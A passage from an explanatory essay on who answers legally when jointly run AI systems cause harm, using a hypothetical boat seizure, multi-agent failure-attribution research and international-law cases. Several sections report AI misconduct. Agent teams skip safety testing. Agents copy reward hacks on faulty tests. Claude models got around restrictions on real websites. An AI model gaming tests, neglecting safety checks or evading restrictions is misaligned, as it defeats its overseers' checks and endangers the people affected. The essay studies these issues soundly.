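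Reid and colleagues also described a hypothetical purchase that goes wrong. A company authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, then corrects the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal with a seller's agent above the new limit. The error lies in the buyer's own systems, and the buyer cannot simply cancel because the seller may already be acting on the deal. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

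In this form, the marketplace's terms serve some of the functions of a founding treaty. They can define what an agent's "order" means, divide liability and name an arbitrator. But they do not bind people who never joined, such as the fishing crew, who had no account with any platform.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

To claim against the right party, a victim or her lawyer has to know what happened. AI researchers call tracing a fault through a system's records "failure attribution". This differs from attribution in international law, but the legal attribution will often depend on the technical one.

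In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this tracing. They collected 184 failed attempts at research questions from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for the first decisive error in each case, meaning one whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in all, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases they marked.

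The researchers then gave the logs to language models, which read each log whole, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the one mature, hand-designed system, the best result for the step was under 9 per cent.

Newer results are better but still too inaccurate to serve as proof. In *DeFA* (2026), researchers reran the step-by-step method on the same cases with three different models. It found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. It still identified the right agent in only 41 to 47 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) confirmed that finding the step is much harder than finding the agent, whichever method researchers use.

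*ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found flaws in three such benchmarks, including cues in Who&When Pro that could let a model guess the answer without following the chain of events. A high score on that test may therefore exaggerate how well a model would trace a real accident, where nobody has planted the error.

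A lawyer would also question the idea of one decisive error. If A's agent misreads a radar image and B's agent fails to check it, correcting either mistake might have saved the crew. Under the researchers' rule, the decisive error is A's because it came first. That helps a developer decide what to repair, but a court might hold both parties responsible.

All this work assumes that somebody has the complete log. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes putting a faint statistical mark in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right keys could tell which agent wrote which passage without any log. The agents' owners would have to agree to this before anything went wrong.

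Many organisations cannot trace even their own agents. In a 2026 industry survey cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28 per cent could connect agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. When the records belong to different owners, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared register of identities and logs that each participant signs and nobody can secretly alter. Without something similar, F could produce records of its model update and A records from its control room, but the crew might still be unable to connect them.

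### Care and cheating in groups of agents

Even a complete log may show only that every agent did its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents take less care in a team than alone. One experiment asked for software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

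The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient, but it could not do both. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to 1,445 dollars. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

The experiments compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and usually repeated each set-up about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3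 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the gap between one agent and a team to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

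Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The researchers thought the document worked by making the agents more cautious, while the safety lead dealt with the diffusion of responsibility.

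Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

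When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the opening round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

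Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who had seen them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In a small-team experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though other researchers have found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats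 than one of OpenAI's.

### Simulated teams and separate owners

These experiments show that agents that behave well alone can behave worse together, even when nobody intends harm. Their percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a system with several owners. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and gave every agent in a team the same model and goal. Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of his experiments and tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

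Separate owners could push the results in either direction. A's agent might check less because it relies on B's agent as the safeguard, or A might distrust B enough to have everything checked twice. Owners who keep separate records are unlikely to trace failures better than the researchers, who often named the wrong agent even with all the logs in one place.

The successful remedy also relied on one party having authority over the whole team. In version 1, A, B and C could give a safety officer that authority in the treaty. In version 2, the company's board could do so. In version 3, B would have to let someone else change its agent, and has little reason to agree unless a regulator or marketplace requires it.

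Incidents outside simulations have so far given a clearer picture of models with a single owner than of models with several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, in ways nobody had intended. Usually a model had run into a restriction and found a way around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do at once because it ran the tests itself. In version 3, A could disconnect its own agent just as quickly, but the agents of B, C and F would keep running until their owners disconnected them too.

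## Whose act is it when a jointly run system does harm?

Even if a complete log showed which component misidentified the fishing boat, we would still have to decide whose act the mistake was. States and organisations can act only through others, so international law needs rules of attribution, which connect a person's conduct to the state or organisation they were working for. Courts developed these rules mainly in cases about soldiers that governments had lent to international missions, and legal scholars have only recently begun to apply them to AI.

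### The two elements of a wrongful act

Under Article 4 of the 2011 Articles, an organisation commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A failure to act can meet this test, so an operator who ignored a warning on his screen could put his organisation in the wrong. The International Law Commission noted that an organisation can breach some obligations without causing damage. If a treaty barred the joint body from tracking private boats without a warrant, doing so would be a breach even if the crew never found out.

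A court has to examine attribution and breach separately, and the party that acted may not be the party bound by the obligation. If the seizure of the boat was the joint body's act alone, the human rights treaties that B has signed would not help the crew, because those treaties probably do not bind the joint body. To rely on them, the crew would have to show that the seizure was also B's act.

Articles 6 to 9 contain the rules on attribution. A claimant needs to satisfy only one of them.

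### Organs, agents and excess of authority

Under Article 6, whatever an organisation's organs and agents do in performing their functions counts as the organisation's act. An organ is a person or entity with that status under the organisation's rules, such as an assembly or a secretariat. The Commission read "agent" broadly to include anyone who acts on the organisation's instructions or under its direction or control. A joint body therefore could not avoid responsibility for an engineer's work just because it did not employ her.

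Purely private acts do not count as the organisation's own. The Commission's example was a UN peacekeeper in Lebanon who moved explosives into Israel. UN lawyers decide whether a soldier was off duty by the capacity in which he acted, not by whether he was in uniform. Even when he was off duty, the UN may be responsible if it failed in a duty to prevent what he did.

Article 8 attributes an official's conduct to the organisation even when she exceeds her powers or disobeys an order, as long as she acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions. Suppose the joint body lets its duty officer order inspections but not seizures. If she orders a seizure anyway, the seizure is still the body's act. The Commission defended this rule as protecting outsiders, who might otherwise have no redress. The crew cannot be expected to know what the body's internal rules allow.

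Under Article 9, an organisation can also take on conduct that was not originally its own by acknowledging and adopting it. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the equivalent rule for states as general guidance in the case of Dragan Nikolić. Unknown men had kidnapped him and delivered him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia, and his lawyers argued that the force had made the kidnapping its own. In 2002 the judges ruled that the force had not done so merely by accepting custody of him.

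A public statement that the joint body stood by the seizure of the boat would come much closer to adoption. The body could also adopt the seizure without adopting the nine days in detention, because Article 9 applies only to the extent that the organisation accepts the conduct as its own.

### Borrowed soldiers

Article 7 covers people who answer to both a state and an organisation. If a state fully transfers an official to an organisation, her conduct is the organisation's alone under Article 6. But states seldom transfer soldiers completely. A state that contributes troops to a UN mission keeps the power to discipline and prosecute them, so their conduct counts as the organisation's act only if the organisation had effective control over it.

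The Commission meant factual control over the specific conduct, so the contract between lender and borrower does not decide whose act it is. Under the UN's model agreement, the UN accepts liability towards outsiders and can recover the money from the contributing state if that state's soldiers were grossly negligent or did the damage on purpose. The Commission pointed out that such an agreement governs only the relationship between its parties and cannot remove an outsider's rights. The same reasoning should apply to the clause in the fighter-aircraft treaty that places all international liability on GIGO, so the clause would not protect Italy from an outsider's claim over something Italy itself had done.

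The UN maintains that in principle it has exclusive control of its peacekeepers, and it has accepted responsibility towards outsiders partly for political reasons. In practice, it has sometimes lacked that control. In Somalia in the early 1990s, several national contingents checked with their governments before obeying the UN commander, and a UN inquiry found that many major operations under the UN flag were entirely outside the UN's command. In April 1994 the commander of the Belgian peacekeepers in Rwanda abandoned a camp in Kigali where refugees had gathered. A Brussels court later held that he had made this decision for Belgium, not for the UN.

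Powers that a state keeps can also bring duties. UN lawyers advised in 1994 that the states contributing troops, not the UN, had to enforce the treaty on trade in endangered species against their own soldiers, because only those states could prosecute them.

### Ultimate control and effective control

The European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can bring claims against European states, took a different approach in 2007, when it decided two cases from Kosovo together. In one, a boy named Behrami had died after finding an unexploded cluster bomb, and his family blamed French troops for not clearing the area. In the other, a man named Saramati had been detained without trial for about six months on the orders of the commander of KFOR, the NATO-led force. The commander was first a Norwegian officer and then a French one.

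No UN official had ordered Saramati's detention, and the judges acknowledged that NATO had effective operational command of KFOR. They nevertheless attributed the detention to the UN, because the Security Council had authorised the force and, in their view, kept "ultimate authority and control". Because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, this finding meant that the Court could not hear the complaints.

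The Commission objected that operational control matters more than ultimate control, because a body with only ultimate control plays hardly any role in the act. It cited more than a dozen scholars who had noted that the Court had not applied effective control as the Commission understood it. The UN Secretary-General also distanced himself from the judgment in 2008, writing that the UN's responsibility in Kosovo would extend only as far as its effective operational control.

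The Court retreated in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), though it did not quite admit this. British troops had held Mr Al-Jedda in Basra, Iraq, in a detention centre that only British forces controlled. Britain argued that the detention was the UN's act because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force there too. The judges held unanimously that it was Britain's. They found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, so they did not have to choose between the two tests.

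The choice of test would matter greatly for a jointly run AI system. If ultimate authority were enough, A, B and C could put the body's assembly formally in charge of the system, and everything the system did would be the body's act, even if one member's officers ran it in practice. The body has only 200,000 euros, so the crew would do better if a court looked at who actually gave the orders.

### The Srebrenica rulings

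Dutch courts have examined effective control in the most detail. Hasan Nuhanović was a UN interpreter at a compound near Srebrenica, in Bosnia, where a Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, was based. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town on 11 July 1995 and then killed up to 8,000 Bosnian Muslims. The American Society of International Law recorded that Nuhanović was on the list of local staff who could leave with Dutchbat. His parents and brother had also taken refuge in the compound but had to leave it because they were not on the list, and all three were murdered.

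A district court rejected Hasan Nuhanović's claim against the Netherlands in 2008 because the UN had been in command. The appeal court reversed that decision in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2013. According to Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013), the judges applied Article 7 because the Netherlands had kept its powers to discipline and prosecute the troops it lent. *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, a case summary in the International Crimes Database, describes the ruling as the first to hold an individual government to account for what its peacekeepers did under a UN mandate.

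The Supreme Court found that the UN and the Netherlands could both have had effective control over the same conduct, so it did not need to decide whether the UN had control. This is very useful to claimants, who have to prove control by only one party and don't have to rule out the others.

A much larger group of relatives, the Mothers of Srebrenica, also sued the Netherlands, after the UN's immunity blocked their claim against the UN. They argued that Dutchbat had done too little to stop the attack. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) took a narrower view of control than the relatives wanted. Both sides accepted that Dutchbat had been an organ of the UN, so instead of Article 7 the court applied a rule from the 2001 Articles that makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

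The relatives argued that a general instruction covering everything the troops later did should count as effective control. The judges rejected this, along with the argument that the Netherlands' power to prevent the conduct was enough. They held that the state must have actually taken part in the specific conduct and given directions about it. The Dutch defence minister had said that casualties had to be avoided and that the soldiers' safety came first, but this did not give the Netherlands control over the soldiers' decisions to abandon observation posts or not to fire. It also did not matter whether Dutchbat had disobeyed UN orders, because under Article 8 of the 2011 Articles such disobedience remained the UN's conduct.

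The appeal court in Nuhanović's case had interpreted control more broadly. The Commission noted that the court counted the ability to prevent the victims' removal as part of effective control. The 2019 ruling is hard to reconcile with that, although the two courts applied different rules.

The Netherlands did gain effective control once it and the UN had decided to evacuate the refugees and the battalion. About 350 men were still inside the compound late on 13 July, and the Bosnian Serbs did not know they were there. Dutchbat knew that the men were likely to be abused or killed if they left, and the judges held that it acted wrongfully by not giving them the choice of staying.

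The Supreme Court of the Netherlands estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping if they had stayed. The appeal court had put it at 30 per cent. The Supreme Court's *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019) explains that the state therefore had to pay 10 per cent of the losses of those men's relatives. The percentage reflected the men's chance of survival if Dutchbat had acted properly, not how liability should be divided between the Netherlands and the UN. The judges assessed the state's wrongdoing under Dutch law, not under the 2011 Articles.

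### One act, several parties

The Commission accepted that a single act can belong to several parties, though it expected this to be rare. For example, if two organisations set up a joint office, everything the office did would be the act of both. An act might also belong to both an organisation and a state if one of the organisation's officials carried out the state's secret instructions while doing her ordinary job.

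More often, several parties each do something different that contributes to the same harm. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of an asylum seeker whom Belgium had sent back to Greece, where the authorities detained him in degrading conditions. The Court held Greece responsible for how it treated him and Belgium responsible for sending him there, without needing to treat either state's conduct as an act of both.

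Jointly run AI systems will probably produce cases of separate acts by different parties more often than cases of shared conduct. One party trains a model, another chooses when to use it and a third acts on the result. A lawyer who asks only "whose act was it?" may miss that there were several acts.

### An AI system as an agent

These cases all concerned people, but the Commission's definition of an agent also covers entities. A system that searches the sea for smugglers on behalf of a treaty body arguably meets that definition, since it helps carry out the task the body was set up to do.

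The main advantage of this reading is that the victim would have less to prove. If the system is an agent, whatever it does within its role is the organisation's act under Article 6. The crew would not have to find out who chose the settings or approved the last update.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, proposed something similar for states and their weapons. The 2001 Articles have no general definition of an agent, so she borrowed the one from the 1949 *Reparation* opinion. She conceded that the judges had a human being in mind, but found nothing in their wording or reasoning that would exclude an object.

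She illustrated the problem with an invented military base. Its automatic defence system identifies people as threats if they carry weapons, come close and seem hostile. One evening, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base carrying machetes for protection and do not respond to warnings. In one version, sentries confirm the system's assessment and the commander orders his troops to fire. In the other, the system fires on its own.

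Pacholska thought that the commander in the first version might have broken no rule if his mistake was honest and reasonable. The victims would then have no claim, but because of the laws of war and not because of AI, since a human sentry could have made the same mistake. When the system fires on its own, she argued, the commander has broken the rules by using a weapon that could not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. He is an organ of his state, so the state is responsible under existing law.

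Her proposal concerns another case, in which a fully autonomous weapon passes its legal review and then fails in conditions like those it was tested in. She thought it unfair to charge the commander so that the state could be held responsible. Instead, courts could treat the weapon as an agent of the state and attribute its conduct to the state, as they would the conduct of a state organ. She said this would be new law. By "fully autonomous" she meant weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, and she wrote in 2022 that none existed.

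### An AI system as a tool

Boutin (2022) argued in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution always starts from something a human did or failed to do. The 2001 Articles mention companies and other entities, but these are made up of people, unlike software. On this view, an AI system is a tool, and a court should ask which person's conduct led to the harm.

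That person may not be the one at the controls. Boutin described several degrees of human involvement:

- Some systems merely help an operator who can see the scene for himself, and his conduct is the basis for attribution.
- Others, such as certain air defences, fire automatically after someone switches them on. The operator has little time to intervene, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits.
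- Many systems are somewhere in between. They recommend a target and a person formally approves it, but he may have no real means of checking a recommendation based on more data than he could ever read. Depending on how much control he really had, a court could rely on his conduct or on that of the officials who adopted the system.

Boutin concluded that there is no responsibility gap for states, because someone always decided to build, buy or use the system. She accepted that if a future system were so independent that no human conduct lay behind its actions, a court could treat it as acting under the state's direction or control. But she disliked this solution because it implies that machines are independent subjects, and she wanted the law to keep people in charge of them. Pacholska would reply that her "agent" has no rights or moral status and that the label serves only to make the state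 responsible.

The wording of the rules gives Boutin some support. The International Court of Justice said in 1999 that UN agents must take care not to exceed the scope of their functions, and it makes little sense to place such a duty on a computer program. But the definition of an agent is deliberately broad, to prevent organisations from escaping responsibility through the way they arrange their work.

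The two writers also disagree about causation. Boutin thought a human act must have caused or contributed to the breach. Pacholska maintained that international responsibility does not depend on causation, so it is enough that the commander, whose acts are the state's, broke a rule by fielding the weapon. They reach the same answer when someone deploys a system carelessly. The case is harder when someone takes care in deciding to use a well-tested system, which then makes an unforeseeable mistake. Under Boutin's approach, a court could still attribute the decision to the state, but might find that it broke no rule because it was made carefully. If the system itself is an agent, the court can compare the system's own act with the rule, and the care people took beforehand may not matter.

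### Organisations that use AI

Most of this debate concerns states. Pacholska's book chapter *Many hands in the black box* (2024) applies it to international organisations, with case studies of the surveillance technology that NATO and Frontex, the EU's border agency, have bought and used. *Many Hands in the Black Box* (2023), a summary from the Asser Institute, where she worked, reports that she interprets "agent" to include equipment an organisation owns. An organisation could not then shift its responsibility to a machine.

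The "black box" in the title is a system whose decisions outsiders cannot explain, and the "many hands" are the people, offices and contractors that help build and run it. Experiments have shown that it is hard to find the agent that caused a failure, even with complete logs. But if all the hands belong to the organisation, a victim does not need to know which of them made the mistake, because Article 6 attributes all their official conduct to the organisation. The problem is much more serious when some of the hands belong to member states that have kept control of their own people.

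Pacholska expected organisations to break privacy rules with AI before they broke the laws of war with it, because few were likely to use AI-enabled weapons soon. She proposed that organisations carry out a legal review of surveillance drones, including their effect on privacy, before using them.

Surveillance can also contribute to physical harm. Human Rights Watch found that private surveillance flights for Frontex, an EU agency, had helped the Libyan coast guard locate migrant boats, according to *Militarized surveillance* (2026) from DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces. The coast guard often returned the migrants to Libya, where they risked detention and abuse. Frontex says the flights serve search and rescue. An Airbus subsidiary is one of the companies operating Frontex's drones. The 2011 Articles would treat such a contractor as an agent if it was helping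 to carry out an organisation's functions, although lawyers dispute whether Frontex is an international organisation.

### When the system does not follow its instructions

AI systems sometimes get around the restrictions people place on them, as Anthropic's models did on real websites. If such a system is an agent of the organisation, Article 8 seems to cover this conduct. The organisation remains responsible when an agent goes against its instructions, provided the agent acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions.

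Neither condition was written for software. A program has no private life, so it is hard to imagine one acting off duty, but the requirement that an act fall within the joint body's functions would still exclude some cases. If the body's system started using its computers to trade shares, a court might find that this had nothing to do with those functions. The body could still be responsible for failing to prevent the trading if an international rule required it to take precautions. By contrast, if the system had permission only to report suspicious boats and ordered a seizure instead, the order would be within the body's work against smuggling.

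If the system is a tool, Article 8 does not apply, because a tool can malfunction but cannot disobey. Pacholska noted that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure in a weapon as *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses what would otherwise be a breach. An organisation could try the same defence and say that nobody could have foreseen how its model behaved. Whether the system is an agent or a tool would then decide the case, because an organisation cannot use an agent's disobedience as an excuse.

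Even so, the defence should often fail. A model that ignores a restriction after its developers have seen similar behaviour in tests is different from a broken spring. If the people in charge knew of the risk and deployed the system anyway, their decision is human conduct, and Boutin's approach would base responsibility on it.

### Control when nobody chose the act

Effective control means control over specific conduct, so the test is difficult to apply to a system that makes thousands of decisions without human approval. People choose where the system operates, what it searches for and the level of certainty required before it acts. They can usually switch it off, but nobody makes the decision to seize a particular boat.

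In the 2019 Srebrenica case, the relatives relied on a general instruction and on a power to prevent the conduct, and the judges found neither sufficient. Those are the two kinds of control people usually have over an autonomous system. A strict reading of the judgment would therefore mean that a state has effective control over what such a system does only if its officials intervene in the particular case.

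There is a reasonable argument against going that far. Suppose the joint body's council lowers the system's threshold for ordering a seizure from 95 to 60 per cent certainty. If the system's estimates are accurate, four in ten of the boats that barely pass the new threshold will be innocent. The council knowingly chose a rule under which patrols would seize boats like the fishing boat, even though it did not choose that particular boat. That choice is more specific than a minister's general wish to avoid casualties. A court that considered all the circumstances, as the Commission recommended, could treat the choice as control.

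The problem is also narrower than it first appears. Under Article 7, the conduct of people a state lends to an organisation is attributed to the organisation if it had effective control over that conduct. Otherwise, the conduct remains attributable to the lending state, so it is attributable to one of them even when control is uncertain. If the organisation runs its own system with its own staff, Article 6 applies without any test of control. Control over the specific act matters most when a victim wants to hold responsible a state that influenced the system but neither owned it nor lent any of the people running it.

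### The fishing boat, party by party

In version 1, a treaty body runs the system that ordered the seizure. No court has decided a case like this, so how the rules apply here is an inference.

The order to seize the boat is very probably the body's act. If the system is an agent, Article 6 applies, or Article 8 if the system went beyond its instructions. If it is a tool, the crew can rely on the conduct of the people who deployed it on the body's behalf. Either way, the crew can attribute the order to the body, but they must still show that the body broke a rule that bound it.

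The firm, F, updated the model a week before the seizure. If the body had given F the job of maintaining the system, F was its agent, because it was helping to carry out one of the body's functions, and a careless update is the body's conduct. This argument would be weaker if F had only sold a finished product. The 2011 Articles do not cover F's own responsibility, because F is neither a state nor an international organisation, so the crew would have to sue F under national law.

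State A's officers staffed the control room. If A transferred them completely, their conduct is attributable to the body. If A kept some authority over them, Article 7 applies, and the crew would want to know who was actually giving the orders. A message from A's navy telling the officers to pass on every alert without checking would be strong evidence that A was. Without such evidence, a court would probably attribute their conduct to the body.

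Even a successful claim against A might recover little. Suppose the officers had a few seconds to review each order, and tests showed that they would have caught one mistake in ten. A court that followed the Dutch approach to lost chances would make A pay 100,000 euros of the crew's 1,000,000 euro loss.

State B's patrol carried out the seizure. The patrol is an organ of B and does not automatically become the body's by following an order from it. If B had placed the patrol at the body's disposal and the crew had no real choice, the body probably had effective control of the seizure. But if the patrol's captain came close enough to see nets and fish and still went ahead on B's standing orders, B's own control is easier to prove. Under the 2013 Srebrenica ruling, a court could attribute the seizure to both B and the body.

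The nine days of detention are a separate act. If B held the crew in its own police cells under its own guards, the case resembles Al-Jedda's, and B would struggle to argue that the detention was the body's act. This may be the crew's best claim, since B is a state with money and has probably signed a treaty against arbitrary detention.

**State C** only voted for the budget. Its delegate represents its government, so the vote is C's own act, but paying for a surveillance system is not the same as seizing a boat. A claim against C would have to depend on its membership of the body or its contribution to another party's wrongful act, and those are subject to different rules.

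## When must the members answer for what their joint body does?

State C did nothing except vote for the joint body's budget, so the crew can claim against C only if membership alone makes a state answerable for what an organisation does. The body can pay only 200,000 euros of the crew's 1,000,000, so the crew's chance of recovering the rest depends largely on the answer. English judges faced a similar question in the 1980s, when an international organisation based in London ran out of money.

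### The Tin Council's debts

The International Tin Council was a treaty body that tried to keep the price of tin steady. Its manager bought tin for a "buffer stock" when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. Its members were the European Economic Community and 23 states, some of them producers and some consumers.

On 24 October 1985 the Council stopped trading with gross commitments of more than £800 million, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, put the Council's liabilities at £900 million, owed to banks and metal brokers. He blamed some members, who had worried about the Council's course but ignored where it was heading, and many creditors, who had failed to reduce their exposure after an official warning.

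Britain offered to pay its share and called on the other members to do the same. The talks failed, and the creditors sued the member states. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the Court of Appeal's decision, immunity would not have protected the states if they had been liable, because the contracts were commercial. The judges therefore had to decide whether the members owed anything.

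The creditors made three alternative arguments: that the Council was only a name under which the states traded, that it was a separate legal person but its members were liable alongside it, or that it had signed contracts as the members' agent. The Court of Appeal rejected all of them in 1988 by two votes to one. Lord Justice Nourse dissented, relying on two legal scholars' view that giving an organisation its own legal personality does not extinguish its members' liability. All three judges thought the members were "at least morally obliged" to give the Council enough money to pay its creditors.

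The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the creditors' appeal in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). Lord Templeman reasoned that a 1972 order had given the Council the legal capacities of a company. The Council had signed the contracts, not its members, and only the parties to a contract are liable under it. The creditors also argued that international law made the members jointly and severally liable, so any one of them could be made to pay the whole debt. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of such a rule. Even if it existed, English judges could not have enforced it, because Parliament had never made the tin treaty part of English law.

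He thought the rule would also be unfair. Every creditor would collect the full amount from Britain, which would then have to ask the other members for their shares, and no English court could make them pay. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but regretted it, because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He thought the obvious just solution was for governments to cover the debts in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but that only diplomats could arrange it.

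They did so two months later, after Britain and Japan offered more than their proportionate shares. Hansard (1990) records a settlement of £182.5 million, of which Britain would pay up to £31.79 million. The creditors recovered a little over a third of the £513 million they had claimed, and the states admitted no liability. A fishing crew has far less influence over governments than the City of London's banks, so it could not expect even this much from diplomacy.

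### Membership alone

The Tin Council case prompted lawyers to look for a general rule. The best-known answer is *The Legal Consequences for Member States of the Non-fulfilment by International Organizations* (1995), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, an association of leading international lawyers. The resolution concludes that no general rule makes states liable for an organisation's obligations "due solely to their membership". This excludes both concurrent liability, where the victim can choose between the organisation and its members, and subsidiary liability, where the victim can turn to the members only after the organisation has defaulted. A state is also not liable merely because it helped to found the organisation for its own purposes, or because the organisation exceeded its powers.

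The International Law Commission took the same position in the 2011 Articles, although it left the rule implicit. It had asked governments whether members should have to compensate a victim if the organisation could not, and nearly all the governments it cited said no. Belarus suggested an exception for organisations that exploit dangerous resources. Iran thought the members whose decisions had contributed to the harm should bear most of the cost. The Commission adopted neither idea, though either might suit a risky AI system.

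The Commission acknowledged that writers are divided. One argument for Nourse's view is that a treaty should not limit the claims of an outsider who never agreed to it. The evidence for the majority view is also weaker than its wording suggests. Much of it comes from governments defending themselves in court, and the Commission noted that the Tin Council judges dealt with international law only incidentally, in disputes about private contracts. Still, a court today would very probably start from the rule that membership alone is not enough to make members responsible.

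Article 40 may require the members to fund the organisation, which is different from owing the victim money. The organisation must take all appropriate measures under its own rules to get the means to make reparation, and the members must do whatever those rules require. The Commission intended the members' duty mainly as a reminder. It suggested that a general duty to finance the organisation might be implied where the rules are silent, but the crew cannot enforce that duty directly. Several organisations had asked for a firmer obligation on their members.

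### Helping, directing and coercing

Articles 58 to 60 can still make a member responsible for what it does to bring about the organisation's wrongful act. They also apply to non-members.

Under Article 58, a state is responsible if it aids or assists the organisation in a wrongful act, knows the circumstances of that act, and would itself have broken an obligation by committing it. The Commission's commentary on the matching rule for states also requires that the help contribute significantly to the act and that the helper intend to facilitate it. Article 58 mentions only knowledge, so there is some doubt about how much a claimant must prove.

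Article 59 applies the same two conditions, knowledge and an obligation binding the state itself, to a state that directs and controls the organisation. The Commission again set a high standard, under which control means dominating the wrongful conduct, not overseeing or influencing it, and direction means actual operational direction, not encouragement. Article 60 covers coercion that leaves the organisation no effective choice. The organisation may then have an excuse, so the coercing state could be the only party left to claim against.

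Under Articles 58 and 59, an act that a member carries out in line with the organisation's rules does not "as such" make that member responsible. Without this exception, the rule about membership would mean little, because an organisation can do hardly anything without its members' votes, money and staff. If voting for a budget counted as assistance, nearly every member could be held responsible whenever the organisation did wrong.

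The Commission admitted that borderline cases would be difficult and expected the number of members and the nature of the state's involvement to decide them. Casting one vote among 190 is plainly participation. In a body of three that needs unanimity, a member that refuses to approve any plan but its own looks more like it is directing the body, even if it never breaks a procedural rule.

The words "as such" also matter because a state's own obligations still apply when its delegate sits in the organisation's assembly. If C had signed a treaty promising not to fund arbitrary detention and then voted to fund it, C would have broken its own promise, and the crew's lawyers could rely on the 2001 Articles instead.

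### Moving an obligation out of reach

Suppose B's human rights obligations require an officer to review the evidence before anyone seizes a boat. B's ministers find this slow, so they persuade A and C to let the joint body order seizures automatically. The joint body has signed no human rights treaty and may have broken no rule. Article 61 is for cases like this, which the Commission calls circumvention. It has three conditions:

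- The organisation has competence in the area that the state's obligation covers.
- The state causes the organisation's act, so there is a significant link between the two.
- The act would have breached the obligation if the state had committed it.

Article 61 applies even if the organisation's act is not wrongful for the organisation, so it is useful against members of a body with few obligations of its own.

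The Commission also read the word "circumvention" to require that the state intended to avoid its obligation. If the organisation's act was an unintended result of what the member did, the member is not responsible. Intention can be hard to prove, because states seldom write down that they are founding an organisation to escape a treaty. Minutes recording B's complaints about its review procedure would greatly help the crew.

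### Promises and reliance

A state can also accept responsibility for the organisation's wrongful act, expressly or by implication, before or after the act occurs. Under Article 62, the acceptance counts only if the state makes it towards the injured party. A promise to fellow members to share the costs is not enough unless it also has legal effect for that party.

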